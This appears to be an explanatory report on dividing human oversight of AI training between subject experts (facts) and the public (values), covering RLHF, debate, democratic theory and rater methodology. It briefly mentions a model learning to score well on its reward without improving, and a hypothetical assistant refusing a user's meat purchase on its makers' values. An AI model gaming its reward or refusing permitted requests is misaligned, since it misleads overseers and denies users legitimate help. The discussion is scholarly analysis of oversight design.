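# Dividing Oversight of AI Between Experts on Facts and the Public on Values

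## How human judgement trains AI, and the proposal to divide it

Dividing oversight between experts and the public is a proposal about who should judge the answers of AI systems. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and test them partly using people's opinions of what the models write. Usually one person reads two answers and picks the better one. Under the proposal, called "the split" in this report, subject experts would judge whether an answer is true and what it is likely to lead to, while members of the public would judge which outcomes are acceptable and which matter more.

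### From raters' choices to a model's behaviour

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next word. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model with only this training, given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some notes on the calendar. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

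Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a large part of that further training. In its first step, developers have the model write two or more answers to a question and ask a rater which is best. A rater is a person who scores or compares AI answers for training or testing. When several raters compare the same answers, developers combine their choices, for instance by majority rule.

Developers then use the choices to train a reward model, a second model whose only output is a score. The usual method borrows a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

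P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made. If A leads by one point, raters are predicted to pick it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent. The score has no meaning beyond predicting these choices. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

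In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model's internal settings so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A rater's choice between two answers about sleep or tax, even a mistaken choice, thus influences answers to questions the rater never saw. Lambert warns that the score is at best a stand-in for what developers want, and that a model can learn to score well without getting better.

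RLHF methods also treat all raters' choices as noisy reflections of one true reward function, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. When two raters disagree, these methods cannot show whether the raters believe different things or want different things.

### Written principles and scalable oversight

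According to Lambert, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published a method, constitutional AI, that replaces many human ratings with a list of written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using a principle such as "Is the answer truthful?", and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second phase, an AI model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices replace the human comparisons, and the rest of RLHF is unchanged.

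Anthropic still works this way, with a much longer document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its model Claude. The company uses the text directly in training, including to rank responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Human ratings are still in use, though. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but can contain systematic errors. Written principles also don't settle whose judgement counts, because somebody has to write them. Conitzer and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers described their first list as put together in a fairly ad hoc way for research.

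Raters may be unable to tell whether an answer is good, which is a harder problem than cost. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 were concerned with making limited human attention go further. It contrasts this with a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Some of these methods break a hard question into easier ones, and others have AI systems criticise each other in front of a human judge. The paper found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

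The proposal to divide oversight belongs to this family of ideas, although it relies more on choosing the right people than on technical methods. A rater without medical training may be unable to judge whether a drug is dangerous but still have a sound view on how much risk is worth taking.

### Three judgements in one rating

Suppose a pregnant woman tells a chatbot that she wants to stop taking her antidepressant because she is worried about the baby, and asks whether she should. The model writes two answers: a cautious one advising her to see her doctor before changing anything, and a supportive one backing her wish to stop. A rater then has to say which is better.

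Part of the rater's task is factual judgement, which concerns what is the case or what will happen. The rater must judge how likely her depression is to return if she stops, whether this drug at this dose puts the child at any risk, what happens if she stops suddenly, and whether she will go to the doctor if a chatbot tells her to. Researchers are still studying some of these questions. A study covered in Talker News' *Pills or no pills?* (2026) found that exposure to antidepressants in the womb could not entirely account for a higher rate of special educational needs among children.

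Other parts of the task call for value judgements about what is good, acceptable or more important. How much risk to the child is acceptable to spare the mother a relapse? Should a chatbot defer to her on a decision about her own body? Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life and also to give weight to her long-term wellbeing, and these may conflict here. The cautious answer may not be the safe one. The same document gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can do damage when a model follows it against the person's interest.

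When a rater records that "this answer is better", they give an overall verdict that combines facts and values. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) give a simple model of this in *Chain of Alignment*. For each outcome, the model multiplies how much the rater wants it by how much the rater expects the answer to change its probability, then adds up the products. An example with three raters and invented numbers shows what information the verdict loses. All three compare the supportive answer with the cautious one, and all count a relapse as one unit of badness.

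| Rater | Expected change in chance of relapse | Expected change in chance of harm to the child | Badness of harm to the child | Sum for the supportive answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +30 points | −2 points | 5 | −30 + 10 = −20 | Cautious |
| Ben | +5 points | −5 points | 5 | −5 + 25 = +20 | Supportive |
| Carla | +30 points | −2 points | 20 | −30 + 40 = +10 | Supportive |

The training data will show two votes for the supportive answer and one for the cautious answer. Yet Ben shares Ana's values and differs from her only in his predictions, so if a psychiatrist could show that Ana's predictions are right, he would change his vote and the majority would flip. Carla already makes the same predictions as Ana but has different values, so no medical evidence would give her a reason to change her vote.

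Konya and colleagues call this merging "normative-empirical conflation". In their example, Alice, a member of the public, rates answers to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive and picks the answer she thinks will help most. Because she has no medical training, she may guess wrong, and her rating then works against what she wants. They add that such errors can hide agreement, because people who disagree about answers may want the same outcome but predict differently which answer will lead to it.

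Real raters do not think in such numbers, and the arithmetic leaves out values that are not about outcomes, such as a conviction that nobody should press a pregnant woman either way. But even without the numbers, nobody can tell from a single choice between two answers which beliefs and priorities produced it.

### The split, weak and strong

The weak form of the split only determines which questions developers ask each group of raters. They ask raters with subject knowledge for factual judgements and raters from the general public for value judgements, and ask neither group for an overall verdict. In the antidepressant case, psychiatrists and obstetricians would estimate the chance of relapse and the risk to the child. Members of the public would say how they weigh those risks against each other, and how far a chatbot should defer to the woman's own wish. The weak form does not specify how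 developers must use the answers, so a developer could treat both sets as advice and overrule either.

In the strong form, each group's answer is also binding in its own domain. The doctors' estimate stands even if most of the public believes that the drug is harmless, and doctors who think that patients' wishes get too much respect have no more say on that than anyone else.

The strong form is much more demanding. Someone has to decide which domain each question belongs to, and this gives them a lot of power because the public has no say on questions classified as factual. Misclassifying a question does less harm under the weak form, because a developer can notice the mistake and ask the other group.

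Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, comes close to the weak form. He recommends that developers break rating into separate dimensions and choose raters and instructions to suit each one. He considers whether a model is right about a medication dose a matter of evidence, to be judged by raters in a position to know. In politically controversial cases, he would give some authority to a representative group of citizens. There is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, for example, but the citizens would decide whether a chatbot should state it or decline to answer. The same prompt can therefore raise one question for experts and another for the public. Konya and colleagues go further by putting a division into practice. In their trial on mental-health prompts, the public approved the objectives and experts wrote the rules for reaching them.

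### Experts alone, or the public alone

One alternative to dividing oversight is to let experts give the overall verdict. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that structured expert reasoning picks up distinctions and degrees of certainty that ratings by crowds of untrained workers miss. The researchers built automated judges to reproduce expert consensus and tested them on political content, where the experts assessed both source quality and the neutrality of the text. Judging source quality seems to be a job for experts, but judging neutrality is less clearly one, because what counts as a fair balance between political positions depends partly on which positions deserve a hearing.

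The opposite arrangement puts every question to the public. Conitzer and colleagues come close to this. They want input from a broad range of people on questions of both truth and value, though they leave open whether more experienced raters should count for more. They expect this to produce fairer systems, wider acceptance and more accurate feedback on factual matters, and for the last they cite research on voting as a way to settle questions of fact.

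Condorcet's jury theorem gives that last hope a mathematical basis. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. So the public is a good judge of fact where ordinary people are more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent. Neither condition is safe to assume for drug risks in pregnancy, where many people may have heard the same rumour.

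In practice, the raters who train AI have often been neither independent experts nor a sample of the public. Coyne quotes the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an influential early RLHF model of 2022, who wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with 75 per cent as a soft threshold, so the raters stood in for the company.

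### A contrary starting point: Irving and Askell

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019, written at OpenAI), an influential early paper on human judgement in AI training, began from the opposite premise, that human values are entangled with many facts. It held that builders of machine-learning models cannot cleanly separate the two. Its example was a rule that mentions gender. To follow the rule, a system must first recognise gender, and several commercial classifiers that misclassified 1 per cent of white men had misclassified up to 34 per cent of black women. A system that got the facts wrong would misapply the value, however well people had chosen it.

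They therefore kept the single question. Raters would say whether a statement or action was better or worse, and "better" would cover both plain facts ("rain falls from clouds") and claims closer to value judgements ("rain is good for plants").

This claim is about building models and does not rule out asking people separate questions. A psychiatrist can estimate the chance of a relapse without saying how bad it would be. Irving and Askell hoped that developers could use books and the internet only as information about the world and rely on human answers to tell good patterns from bad, which is a rough division of labour. Their premise is harder to reconcile with the strong form of the split, which needs a boundary between facts and values firm enough to support binding authority.

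Irving and Askell proposed helping raters who lacked knowledge, rather than handing part of the question to somebody else. In the method they favoured, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For the pregnant woman's question, one system might raise the danger of relapse and the other might dispute how large it is, and the judge would then give an overall verdict. The systems' arguments supply the expertise, but the lay judge decides on both facts and values. Irving and Askell hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, because an honest opponent could expose the lie. They thought this might hold only for judges above some threshold of ability, and that with weaker judges, debate could amplify the judges' biases.

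AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so the pair proposed experiments in which people played every part, for example with two experts as debaters, one of them lying, and a layperson as judge. They had tried this informally on questions in theoretical computer science. In one early attempt, the layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate, they let the judges ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest side. They also wanted to find out whether researchers could identify or train unusually good judges, much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

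AI systems have since taken over the role of the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the use of debate to produce reward labels for training, with a model as the judge. It also cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared oversight methods across four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

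## Why experts for facts and the public for values: Lippmann, Dewey and the question of authority

The case for the split rests on three premises:

1. Some people know far more than others about the facts that bear on an AI system's answers.
2. Nobody has comparable expertise about values or, if somebody does, it gives them no comparable authority.
3. Each question should go to the people best placed to settle it.

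These claims seem to imply that experts should settle factual questions and the public should settle value questions. The conclusion about the public needs a further premise, which is that where nobody has a special claim to decide, everyone affected has an equal claim. Without it, the lack of experts on values is a reason not to leave value questions to experts, but a developer could still use its own values.

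"Best placed" can also mean either most likely to be right or entitled to decide. A surgeon is more likely than her patient to be right about whether he will survive an operation, but he has the right to decide whether to have it. The split assigns facts to experts because they are likely to be right, and values to the public because the public is supposed to have a right to decide.

Much of this argument goes back to a 1920s dispute about democracy between Walter Lippmann and John Dewey. Both wrote about government, and neither proposed the split between experts on facts and the public on values in its current form.

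### Lippmann: citizens cannot know enough

Lippmann, an American journalist, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to a picture of the world in their heads, which he called a pseudo-environment. For public affairs, that picture is mostly second-hand. In one of his examples, US senators read in the *Washington Post* on 29 September 1919 that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast on orders from the British Admiralty. The first senator to speak asked whether the report was true, and the next asked what would have happened if marines had been killed. Soon Republicans were using the landing against the League of Nations and a Democrat was defending it as legal, even though they were debating a resolution to find out the facts. The report was wrong about the orders, as the marines had landed at Italy's request to protect Italians.

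Lippmann blamed the public's poor understanding of public affairs more on circumstances than on stupidity. People have little time for the subject, news reaches them in very short messages, and officials control much of what they see. He didn't expect newspapers to solve these problems, because he thought they could report reliably only what some institution had already recorded.

Three years later, in *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) was gloomier. He admitted that he spent most of his time watching public business and still could not form a worthwhile opinion on every question put to voters, and that he had never met a president or a professor who could. He cited a study of the 1923 election for mayor of Chicago, in which 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible people voted. About a quarter of the non-voters interviewed said they were not interested.

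He thinks good values do not make up for missing facts. He tells of an absent-minded professor who walks into a tree at twilight, raises his hat and says, "Excuse me, sir, I thought you were a tree." The professor's manners are faultless, but he is wrong about what he bumped into. Alice, the rater in Konya and colleagues' example, is in the same position because she means well but has no medical training.

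Lippmann's remedy in the 1922 book was a permanent "intelligence bureau" for each of the ten departments then represented in the US cabinet. Its staff would have jobs for life, protected funding, and the right to examine any paper and question any official. They would investigate but take no part in decisions, because an expert who cares which decision is made begins to see what he wishes to see. In Lippmann's example, a Secretary of State who consults his Far Eastern Division wants to know what people in Japan and China think and are likely to do, not whether his experts like Japanese policy.

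Lippmann's position on facts is very close to the split between experts and the public. He also saw its main danger, which is that experts would be tempted to pass on only the facts they thought appropriate. The subtler the question, the more unaccountable power they would have, so he wanted investigators and decision-makers to have different bosses and, if possible, separate funds.

But Lippmann meant the bureaus to serve officials, and the public only incidentally. He wanted to take the burden of expert reports off the citizen and put it on the responsible administrator. In his example, the Secretary of State chooses the policy. An AI company that consulted psychiatrists about antidepressants and then weighed the risks itself would fit this scheme better than one that asked a sample of citizens to weigh them.

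For Lippmann, the public's job was mostly to watch procedure. He imagines a conference during a steel dispute between Judge Gary, for the company, and Mr Foster, for the workers. Gary says the men are well paid and Foster says they are exploited. A neutral chairman calls for wage tables. Under questioning, Foster narrows his charge to three groups of workers and says that by "exploited" he means they do not earn a living wage. The chairman checks official household budgets and prices, then rules that one group can live on its pay and two cannot. Gary replies that higher wages would ruin the company but refuses to open his books, and the chairman reports this to the public. Only then, Lippmann thought, could the public form an opinion worth having. But both sides object to the official budgets, and the chairman refuses to discuss them. The decision about how much a family needs, which is partly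 a value judgement, has therefore already been made elsewhere.

*The Phantom Public* gives the public an even smaller role. In seven principles, Lippmann says that the public should look at a small sample of outward behaviour, ask whether each party to a dispute is following a settled rule or just its own will, and support whoever is following the rule. It should not judge the merits of the dispute or try to anticipate, analyse or solve the problem. He adds that public opinion has no duty to "attempt justice or impose a moral precept".

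Lippmann disagrees most clearly with the split over who should settle questions of value. He accepted that nobody is an expert on values. Moral codes conflict, he wrote, and no principle determines how many coal miners or bankers a society ought to find work for. But he wanted the people directly involved, rather than the public, to reach a settlement by consent, and he expected everyone else to meddle. He mainly distinguished insiders from outsiders, and the same person is an insider on one matter and an outsider on most others. When the pregnant woman from the earlier example asks about her antidepressant, the insiders are the woman and her doctors. Lippmann would have kept a body like a random sample of citizens away from the merits of her case.

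That objection is weaker when a developer has to write one rule for millions of conversations. The people affected are too many to settle the matter among themselves, so somebody has to choose on behalf of those who are absent.

### Dewey: the shoe that pinches

John Dewey, an American philosopher, replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), which acknowledged a large debt to both of Lippmann's books. Among other things, Dewey argued against the idea that experts should govern because the masses are too ignorant to. Lippmann did not quite hold that view, since he wanted to keep experts out of decisions. Dewey answered that if ordinary people are as ignorant and unstable as this argument assumes, they will not submit quietly to rule by intellectuals. He added that experts are most reliable on technical questions, which come up only after somebody has settled the general policy.

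Dewey's best-known argument is that the man who wears a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. In his view, experts who lose contact with the people they serve stop knowing what those people need. They become a class with private interests and private knowledge, which in social matters, Dewey says, "is not knowledge at all".

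Dewey's wearer knows a fact that the shoemaker doesn't, which is that the shoe pinches. The example therefore doesn't fit the split between public values and expert facts, though it could easily be read as an early statement of it. Women who have stopped taking an antidepressant in pregnancy may likewise know how withdrawal felt, or whether a stern warning made them less willing to talk to a doctor. A developer who asked the public only how much various harms matter would never learn this. Dewey's reason for giving the public a say implies that it should have a say on some of the facts too.

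Dewey also gave experts a smaller role than the strong form of the split would. He wrote that their expertise lies in discovering facts and making them known, not in framing policies or carrying them out. The public must be able to judge what the findings mean for its common concerns, but it does not need the skill to run the investigations. Dewey's public therefore receives the facts and reaches an overall verdict, whereas the split asks the public only for its values and leaves somebody else to combine them with the facts.

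Dewey also valued discussion because he thought people discover their shared interests partly by arguing about them. He cited the politician Samuel Tilden's view that how a majority forms matters more than the fact that it is a majority. A survey of people who never meet would leave out this discussion. Dewey wanted governments to treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them once the consequences were known, which implies that collecting the public's values once is not enough.

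Dewey answered the objection that he overestimated the public by saying that nobody could tell how well people would judge, because they had never had decent information. A mechanic can talk about ohms and amperes as Isaac Newton could not, because of what he has been given to work with. Lippmann had made a similar concession in 1922, writing that all anyone knows is how people behave in response to a very inadequate picture of society. Because his evidence of bad judgment comes from people with poor information, it is weak evidence of how they would judge with good information. Dewey gave few details of how to improve matters. He put much of his hope in a revival of face-to-face local communities, but said that he could not predict whether it would happen. It is hard to see how that would work for a chatbot with users in many countries.

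### Christiano: citizens choose the aims

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano takes a position much closer to the split. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) holds that citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose the aims of their society and everyone else faithfully pursues those aims. Choosing aims includes deciding how much of one to give up for another, and experts then work out the means.

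*Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) describes how this division would work. Citizens mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civic groups have put together. Experts contribute what they know and can filter out aims that are incompatible with scientific findings. Their knowledge reaches the public through a chain of people who each understand part of what the last one said. For example, an economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to the public.

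Christiano argues that citizens should choose the aims because they disagree so much about what matters, and in what order, that there is no public standard for identifying people who know more about values. He does not say that everybody is equally wise about values, and he allows that individuals can sometimes recognise people who know more than they do. But any official choice of moral experts would be partisan, and a state that gave them extra power would be publicly favouring some people's interests over others'. Christiano's claim is more modest than that of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who denies that there are any experts on values, and it is easier to defend. It also helps to fill the gap in the argument for the split, because if people disagree deeply and nobody can publicly establish a better claim to decide, giving everyone an equal say is a way of treating them as equals.

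Christiano first thought it was enough that experts actually pursued the citizens' aims. A critic, Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable grounds for believing this, and a way to respond when they stop believing it. He thinks competition between parties and experts can provide these grounds without everyone having to learn economics, because rivals have a reason to point out when somebody relies on bad science. Most AI development has no obvious equivalent. By this standard, members of the public are not in control if they tell a company their priorities and never hear what it did with them.

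Christiano also gives an example that challenges Dewey's shoe analogy. For a long time, people did not think that free-wheeling talk about sex in the office could intimidate and silence women. Christiano suggests that a society sincerely committed to equality could have made this mistake, and that the women themselves may not have clearly understood the effect. The concept of sexual harassment, and some understanding of its effects, took decades to develop. So the wearer doesn't always know where the shoe pinches, and people with good aims can do harm when they have false beliefs.

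People may even be wrong about what their own values require. Ivanković discusses Emma Bullock's example of a Muslim patient who refuses an intravenous drip because he wrongly believes it would break his fast. Ivanković answers that such mistakes are possible mainly where someone has tied their values to an outside authority, such as religious doctrine. He is more worried about wording. People often choose differently between the same options when the description changes, so whoever drafts the question has some power over the answer. Under the split, the drafters would probably be the developer or its experts.

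### Moral expertise, and whether it would matter

Some philosophers think that moral experts exist. In the classic case for this view, "Moral Experts" (1972), Peter Singer argues that somebody who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think about them, should reach a sound conclusion more often than somebody who does not. It would be odd if ethics were the one subject in which study made no difference. A citizen asked how far a chatbot should defer to a pregnant patient may never have thought about paternalism, while a medical ethicist may have spent twenty years on it. The ethicist might notice that the citizen's answer contradicts what the citizen just said about smokers.

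Critics reply that nobody can check a moral expert's record. Anyone can compare a psychiatrist's predictions of relapse with what happened to her patients. No similar test exists for the judgement that a relapse was worth risking, because people who disagree about that will also disagree about what counts as getting it right. Trained ethicists also disagree with each other. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. A real expert should be less affected by the order, although that is only one part of judging well.

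Ethicists still have something to offer. Disagreement among them does not prove there is no right answer, and they are skilled at finding contradictions. But a contradiction can usually be removed in more than one way, and an ethicist's training does not settle which way a citizen should choose. Under the weak form of the split, ethicists could help members of the public think a question through before answering it.

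David Estlund, another political philosopher, grants in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people may know better than others what a government ought to do, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" In his view, authority over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and no list of wise people would pass that test. Even if the people on it were better educated, others could reasonably suspect them of sharing biases that cancel out the advantage.

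Estlund's objection protects the public's role from moral experts, but it also threatens the strong form of the split. If psychiatrists know how likely a relapse is, we have an excellent reason to believe them, but not yet a reason to make their estimate binding on a chatbot that talks to everyone. Coyne draws a similar line between raters who supply evidence and raters who have authority. A supporter of the strong form could answer that people with very different values can usually agree on how to check a medical prediction, so they can accept a doctor's authority on it even though they could never accept a bishop's or a philosopher's authority on values. I think that answer is good where most people trust the profession.

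 It is much weaker on a subject such as vaccines, where many people do not.

### Who should choose an AI system's values?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, bring this dispute to AI. They separate the technical problem of getting rules into a model from the normative problem of choosing the rules. RLHF and constitutional AI address the technical problem, so a developer can use either method with values from philosophers or from the public. They call an approach "epistocratic" if it relies on moral theories or moral experts, and "democratic" if it lets the people affected decide. Their experts are experts on what ought to be done, unlike the doctors and engineers who supply the facts when oversight is split, so their paper bears only on who should supply the values.

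Nobody can prove that a value is correct, and people are not even sure whether moral questions have correct answers. A proof would justify building the value into a model. Without one, supporters of democratic approaches hope to justify the choice politically, on the grounds that everyone affected had a say.

One reason to let the public decide questions of value is that it might give better results. People may know what is good for them better than experts do, but Steingrüber and Baum point out that supporters still have to show this for AI and explain cases where voters seem to act against their own interests. Supporters may also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, but the theorem would also support a vote by a panel of moral experts. It also assumes that there is a correct answer to find, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that began by doubting that there is one.

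Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in an argument about coercion. If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of the values its makers gave it, the makers seem to be imposing those values on you. But whether this is coercion depends on your alternatives. You are no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket if you can easily use another assistant or walk to the shop, but you may well be coerced if everyone has to shop through that one assistant. The public's claim to choose the values is therefore stronger when a few similar systems dominate, and breaking up a monopoly might protect users without a public vote on values.

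Voting has its own problems. The rules of a fair vote already rely on values, such as equality, that some of the people affected may reject, and whatever everyone can agree on may be too minimal to guide a model.

Moral experts, meanwhile, have a way of handling uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Take some invented numbers. The designers of the shopping assistant think there is a 60 per cent chance that buying meat is harmless and worth 1 unit, and a 40 per cent chance that it is a serious wrong worth −10. The expected value of buying it is

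0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

so the assistant refuses, although its designers think that the purchase is probably fine. The rule is clear enough, but somebody has to choose the 40 per cent and the −10, and these are the things people disagree about.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone and that a hybrid may suit at least some uses of AI. This is far from endorsing the split. In one hybrid they mention, the public would say which considerations matter, and moral experts could then add to the list or veto items on it. That would give experts more power over values than the split allows.

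### Can experts speak for the public?

A developer might hope to skip consulting the public if experts want much the same things as everyone else. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, provide some evidence on whether the two groups do want the same things. They surveyed 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person saw 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do or be like in ten years, such as that it "destroys many jobs". Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it would be positive or negative overall if it happened. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

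| Average rating | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Personal risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts were more positive on average, but across the 71 topics the two groups' value ratings had a correlation of 0.855, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Both can be true because a correlation ignores differences in level. If the experts had rated every topic exactly 16 points higher than the public, the correlation would have been 1. The experts' ratings are therefore a good guide to which developments the public likes more than others, but not to whether it wants them. For AI that is ahead of humans in its abilities, the experts' average was +24.6 and the public's was −14.6. On AI dividing society, however, the experts were much more negative than the public, at −78.1 against −40.1.

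The gap between experts and the public in how they value AI may reflect different values as well as different beliefs. Brauner and colleagues ran a regression, a statistical model that predicts overall value from perceived risk and benefit. When its weights are applied to the averages in the table, the public's lower estimate of benefit accounts for about 14 points of the 16-point gap and its higher estimate of risk for about 5, with roughly 4 points going the other way. In separate regressions for each group, benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Calling something "useful" is partly a value judgment, so these results don't show that the public is mostly misinformed about benefits or that experts could close the gap by explaining them. On the statement that AI destroys many jobs, the groups saw nearly the same personal risk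 (+46.4 for experts, +48.7 for the public) and both thought it fairly likely. The experts still rated it slightly positive overall, at +2.9, while the public gave it −33.5. A difference like that may have more to do with whose gains and losses people have in mind than with what they know about AI.

The survey has several weaknesses as a test of the split. The value question asked for an overall verdict, and people spent only about ten minutes on the whole questionnaire. Only about 25 experts rated each topic, so the figures for single topics are rough. The experts were younger than the public, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51, and 78 per cent of them were men. These differences may explain part of the gap. The experts all specialised in AI, and psychiatrists or ethicists might differ from the public in other ways. Even so, a company that relied on experts like these to represent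 the public would probably get the order of the public's preferences roughly right but overestimate how much of this AI people want.

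## Splitting one rating into separate questions

A developer who wants facts from doctors and values from the public has to replace "Which answer is better?" with several narrower questions. The developer first lists the reasons a rater might prefer either answer. In the antidepressant case, a rater might expect a relapse or believe that a chatbot should never encourage patients to change their treatment on their own. The developer then turns each reason into a separate question for either the doctors or the public.

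The questions are harder to word than they seem. A doctor asked "Is it dangerous to stop?" must decide how much risk counts as dangerous before she can answer. A better question is "Out of 100 women like this patient who stop now, how many will relapse within six months?", because it calls only for a prediction. Questions for the public tend to leave people guessing at facts. Asked whether a chatbot should support the woman's wish to stop, many will guess at the medical risk. It is better to tell them the risk and ask whether it is worth taking.

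The developer must then decide how to check the answers and how to combine them into one result. Both decisions depend on why a rater's answer should count.

### Coyne's three roles for raters

Coyne describes three roles a rater can have. In the first, which he calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case. The raters should answer as the designers would, and the designers lose nothing by overruling them. In the second, evidence, raters know something that the designers do not. This may be a fact about the world, such as the right dose of a drug, or a fact about the community, such as what most people find offensive. In the third, authority, raters' answers give the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the designers think the answers are wrong.

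Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has any authority over an AI company. A group can have some if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to be bound by it, which companies seldom do explicitly. One objection is that the company recruits the raters and writes their questions, so they answer to it. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies to supervise the governments themselves, and that a company could also keep its distance once the process is running. This reply depends on the company actually keeping its distance, because a group it can dismiss after an unwelcome answer is only advisory.

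Each role calls for a different way of collecting ratings:

| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | Typical question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' answers or with each other | The majority's choice is usually enough |
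| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Compare them with each other | The majority's choice is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what the community thinks | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Avoid both comparisons | Keep the percentages |
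| Authority | A random, representative sample | How should the system weigh helpfulness against harmlessness? | Avoid both comparisons | Majority vote is a starting point, but fairness to minorities may require more |

The split treats doctors' answers as evidence about facts. Its strong form gives the public authority, but in its weak form the public's answers may only be evidence of what people want, like an opinion poll.

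Coyne argues that a developer cannot both give raters authority and use them as an extension of itself, because choosing people who agree with the designers destroys the independence that authority requires. Raters can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because of how courts select jurors.

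He also describes two problems that arise when developers mix up the roles. If the instructions don't specify whose standard to apply, some raters will guess at company policy while others follow their own conscience, and the reward model learns from a mix of both. A company may also tell the public that independent raters made a decision when it had picked and coached them to agree with it. The raters then appear partly to blame for a bad answer, although the company kept control.

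### Why agreement tests facts but not values

Developers often judge the quality of ratings by how often raters agree, which is reasonable for questions of fact. If two psychiatrists read the same notes and one puts the chance of relapse at 5 per cent and the other at 30, at least one has probably made a poor estimate. Agreement is reassuring if they worked independently, although both may have learned the same mistake.

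Two members of the public who disagree about whether to risk a relapse may both have reported their values perfectly. If 60 people in 100 would take the risk and 40 would not, two people picked at random will agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), barely more than the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses. A developer that required 75 per cent agreement would have to discard every question on which the public was more evenly divided than about 85 to 15, and those are the questions on which it most needs to know what the public thinks.

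Some standard advice on rating is therefore good for questions of fact and harmful for questions of value. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) recommends that people who rate summaries of texts use separate criteria, such as accuracy and coverage, and practise until they come within one point of an expert's score on at least ten summaries. It also recommends later discarding the work of raters who stray too far from the experts. This should catch people who misread the text. On the relapse question, it would teach the 40 dissenters to copy the experts or else remove them. Hagendorff and Fabi are themselves wary of some kinds of agreement. In one earlier project, researchers agreed on 73 per cent of summaries when they worked separately and 95 per cent after discussion, and Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that a wish to conform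 may explain part of the rise.

A developer can check answers to questions about values even when people disagree. The developer can test whether respondents understood the question, whether they would give the same answer a week later, and whether the sample resembles the population.

### Separate pipelines, and the 2020 election

Because the roles need such different methods, Coyne would have developers use a separate pipeline for each quality they want to train, with its own raters, instructions, checks and method of combining answers. Changing only how answers are combined would not be enough, because no voting rule can recover the views of people whom a developer has already excluded for disagreeing.

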